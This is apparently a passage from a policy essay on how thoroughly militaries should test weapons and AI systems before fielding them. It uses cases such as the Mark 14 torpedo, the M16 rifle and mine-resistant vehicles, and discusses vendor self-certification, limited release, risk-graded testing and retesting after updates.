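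Submarine captains reported failures of the Mark 14 torpedo from the first weeks of the war, but the Navy's ordnance bureau tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the height of the holes, which proved that the torpedoes ran too deep. The Navy did not correct the firing pin until the autumn of 1943, after a submarine had fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. Both tests were cheap enough that the Navy could have done them before the war. The case also shows the risk of relying on feedback from users, since the Navy had that feedback and took almost two years to act on all of it.

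The M16 rifle reached American troops in Vietnam in large numbers in the mid-1960s, after the Army had changed the gunpowder in its ammunition. The new powder left more residue and made the rifle fire faster, which contributed to jams. Early rifles also lacked a chrome-lined chamber to resist corrosion in the humidity, and many soldiers had no cleaning kits. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* quotes a Marine who reported that as many as half the rifles failed in some fights. A trial of the new ammunition in the jungle, with ordinary soldiers and their actual supplies, could have revealed the problem. The Army later corrected the faults, and versions of the rifle have served for decades.

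These failures helped persuade Congress to create the Pentagon test office in 1983, according to POGO. In August 2025, after its staff cuts, the office dropped the operational testing of the XM7, the M16's successor, from its oversight list. In its most recent annual report before that, the office had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, was unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

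Mine-resistant vehicles are the best example in favor of early fielding. By 2007 roadside bombs were the leading cause of death among American troops in Iraq, and many soldiers travelled in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. That May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect explosions, the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The Pentagon ordered thousands from several makers and shipped them to Iraq while tests continued.

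Rushing the vehicles into service caused problems. They were tall and heavy, some rolled over, and they were so poorly suited to Afghanistan's roads that the Pentagon ordered a lighter model in 2009. Officials still credited them with saving thousands of lives, though economists have disputed how much safer they were than cheaper armoured vehicles.

Gates's decision fits the numerical example well. Armies in southern Africa had used V-shaped hulls for decades, so a fatal flaw in the basic idea was unlikely. Humvees gave poor protection from bombs that exploded underneath them, so the possible gain was large. Failures such as rollovers were also easy to notice. Few AI systems meet all three conditions, although software that only keeps a drone on course after its pilot has chosen a target may come close.

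### Whose lives count

The calculation above adds all lives together, regardless of who gains and who loses. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, disputes that approach. He imagines driverless cars that cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but in which all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would accept that, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

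War widens the gap between those who benefit from a technology and those who bear its risks. Soldiers get most of the protection from a new weapon, while civilians near its targets bear much of the risk from its errors without having agreed to it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues on ethical grounds that a state may develop such weapons to protect its people but must test them rigorously before deploying them.

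Supporters of speed can answer that delay also endangers civilians if the older weapon is less accurate. That is a good answer when someone has measured the civilian harm from both weapons. Koopman suggests requiring a system to meet several separate limits, so that a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. A weapon, for example, might have to be no worse than current practice for soldiers and also no worse for civilians.

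*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Suppose 1,000 analysts each misread one image in ten. They will mostly misread different images, so a second analyst can catch many of the errors. A thousand copies of one model would all misread the same images, so a second copy would catch none of the errors. An enemy who finds an image that fools one copy can use it against all of them.

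A shared fault is also easier to repair, since one update can correct every copy, while an army would have to retrain its analysts one by one. But the army has to find the fault first. Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that accepting lower standards to win a race with China could help China by leaving more weaknesses to exploit.

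### Who decides that a system is ready

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon also help decide how to test it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) note that industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own testing. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the authority the FAA gave Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which found that contractors often left basic details of their algorithms out of the unit's responsible-AI worksheets. The unit lacked the staff and tools to check, and depended on the suppliers to monitor themselves.

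Manufacturers argue that their engineers understand the products best and that government testers are scarce. Both points are true, and the shortage has grown since the Pentagon cut its test office. But they are better reasons to give government testers the manufacturers' data than to let manufacturers judge their own products. Khlaaf and West make a similar distinction, based on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. They write that technical experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether it is acceptable.

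Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues for rebuilding the government's own expertise. In Cummings (2017), she questioned whether defence companies would be able to test autonomous weapons adequately. At a conference covered in AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, she said 36 fighter pilots had died in three years of her Navy service because of problems that testing could have detected, such as designs that ignored pilots' workload. Navy fighters already went through formal trials, so her example supports better-designed tests at least as much as longer ones.

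### Whether troops will use it

Critics also argue that haste can slow adoption, because soldiers may abandon a tool that fails them early. Toh and Ayoub expect proper safeguards to build trust and so encourage the use of AI. They describe the Army's augmented-reality headset, which had cost the Army about $1.5 billion by 2023. Auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept it, and most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment.

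The headset made people uncomfortable, which is a different problem from distrust of an AI's advice. There is little public evidence that troops have abandoned AI tools out of distrust, and laboratory experiments have more often found people trusting software too much. The Air Force still treats trust as something it has to build. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making the service's leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. According to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), Kendall recommends simulations and exercises to build pilots' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft. Such exercises can also reveal faults, provided someone records them.

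### Limited release

An army can give a system to a few units and restrict where they use it while testing continues, rather than fielding it everywhere or waiting. In the bomb-warning example, releasing the software to a tenth of the convoys would cut the worst result from 90 deaths to 9 and the best from 30 lives saved to 3, leaving the 25 percent threshold unchanged.

A small release lets testers learn from real conditions. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that experience with driverless cars shows that simulation alone is not enough to find hidden faults. She wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI, where a failure would do less harm than in combat.

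The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100. Commanders who hear that the system works will also ask for it before the results are in, and those who are refused it will suffer from the delay.

Toh and Ayoub propose restricting urgent exemptions from the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons to genuine emergencies and setting a time limit on them. But a war can outlast any time limit, and renewals can become routine. They note that waivers of the safeguards in a 2024 presidential memorandum on national security AI lasted a year, but officials could renew them indefinitely.

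### Testing in proportion to the harm

An army could also match the amount of testing to the harm a failure would do, as aviation does. One common scale, which Khlaaf and West reproduce, has four safety integrity levels. A safety function may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed at level 1, and no more than 0.01 percent at level 4. To be 95 percent confident that a function meets its limit, testers would need 29 trials without a failure at level 1 and about 30,000 at level 4. An army could field software for sorting maintenance records after a few days of testing and keep its long trials for weapons.

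Risk grades are hard to rely on because software does not stay in the job for which it was graded. A language model that officers first use to summarise reports may be ranking targets a month later. Whoever assigns the grade also has a reason to choose a low one, and Boeing's grading of the 737 MAX's flight-control software shows how serious the consequences of that choice can be.

Wallin (2025), of the think tank CNAS, would similarly loosen the safety rules for testing uncrewed aircraft. Because nobody is aboard, testers could take more risks and finish sooner. They would still have to protect people nearby, as the Navy learned when one of its drone boats capsized a support boat.

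In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings calls for a ban on using generative AI to control or direct weapons until researchers can model and predict its false outputs. She thinks the possible harm is too great to rely on any current test. The ban would probably cover a project that Toh and Ayoub describe, in which an OpenAI model would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. An opponent of the ban could reply that the model only translates and that the commander could check the translation before the drones move, but that check would itself need testing under time pressure. Another objection is that a rival power might ignore the ban.

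### Retesting after updates

Fast updates are central to the case for speed, but Koopman notes that any update can introduce a serious new problem and weaken the evidence from earlier versions. Jane Pinelis, an AI engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, recommends testing early, often and in a repeatable way, according to AFCEA. Testers could run automated checks on every new version and save expensive trials with soldiers for large changes. But they cannot assume that a small change to a learned model will have a small effect.

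Retesting is hardest to justify when the update is an urgent repair. If new jamming is bringing down most of a unit's drones, a two-week retest means two more weeks of lost drones and failed missions. The unit could fly the new version while testers examine it, and go back to the old one if they find a fault. But it would then have to choose between a new version with a known fault and an old version that loses most of its drones to jamming.
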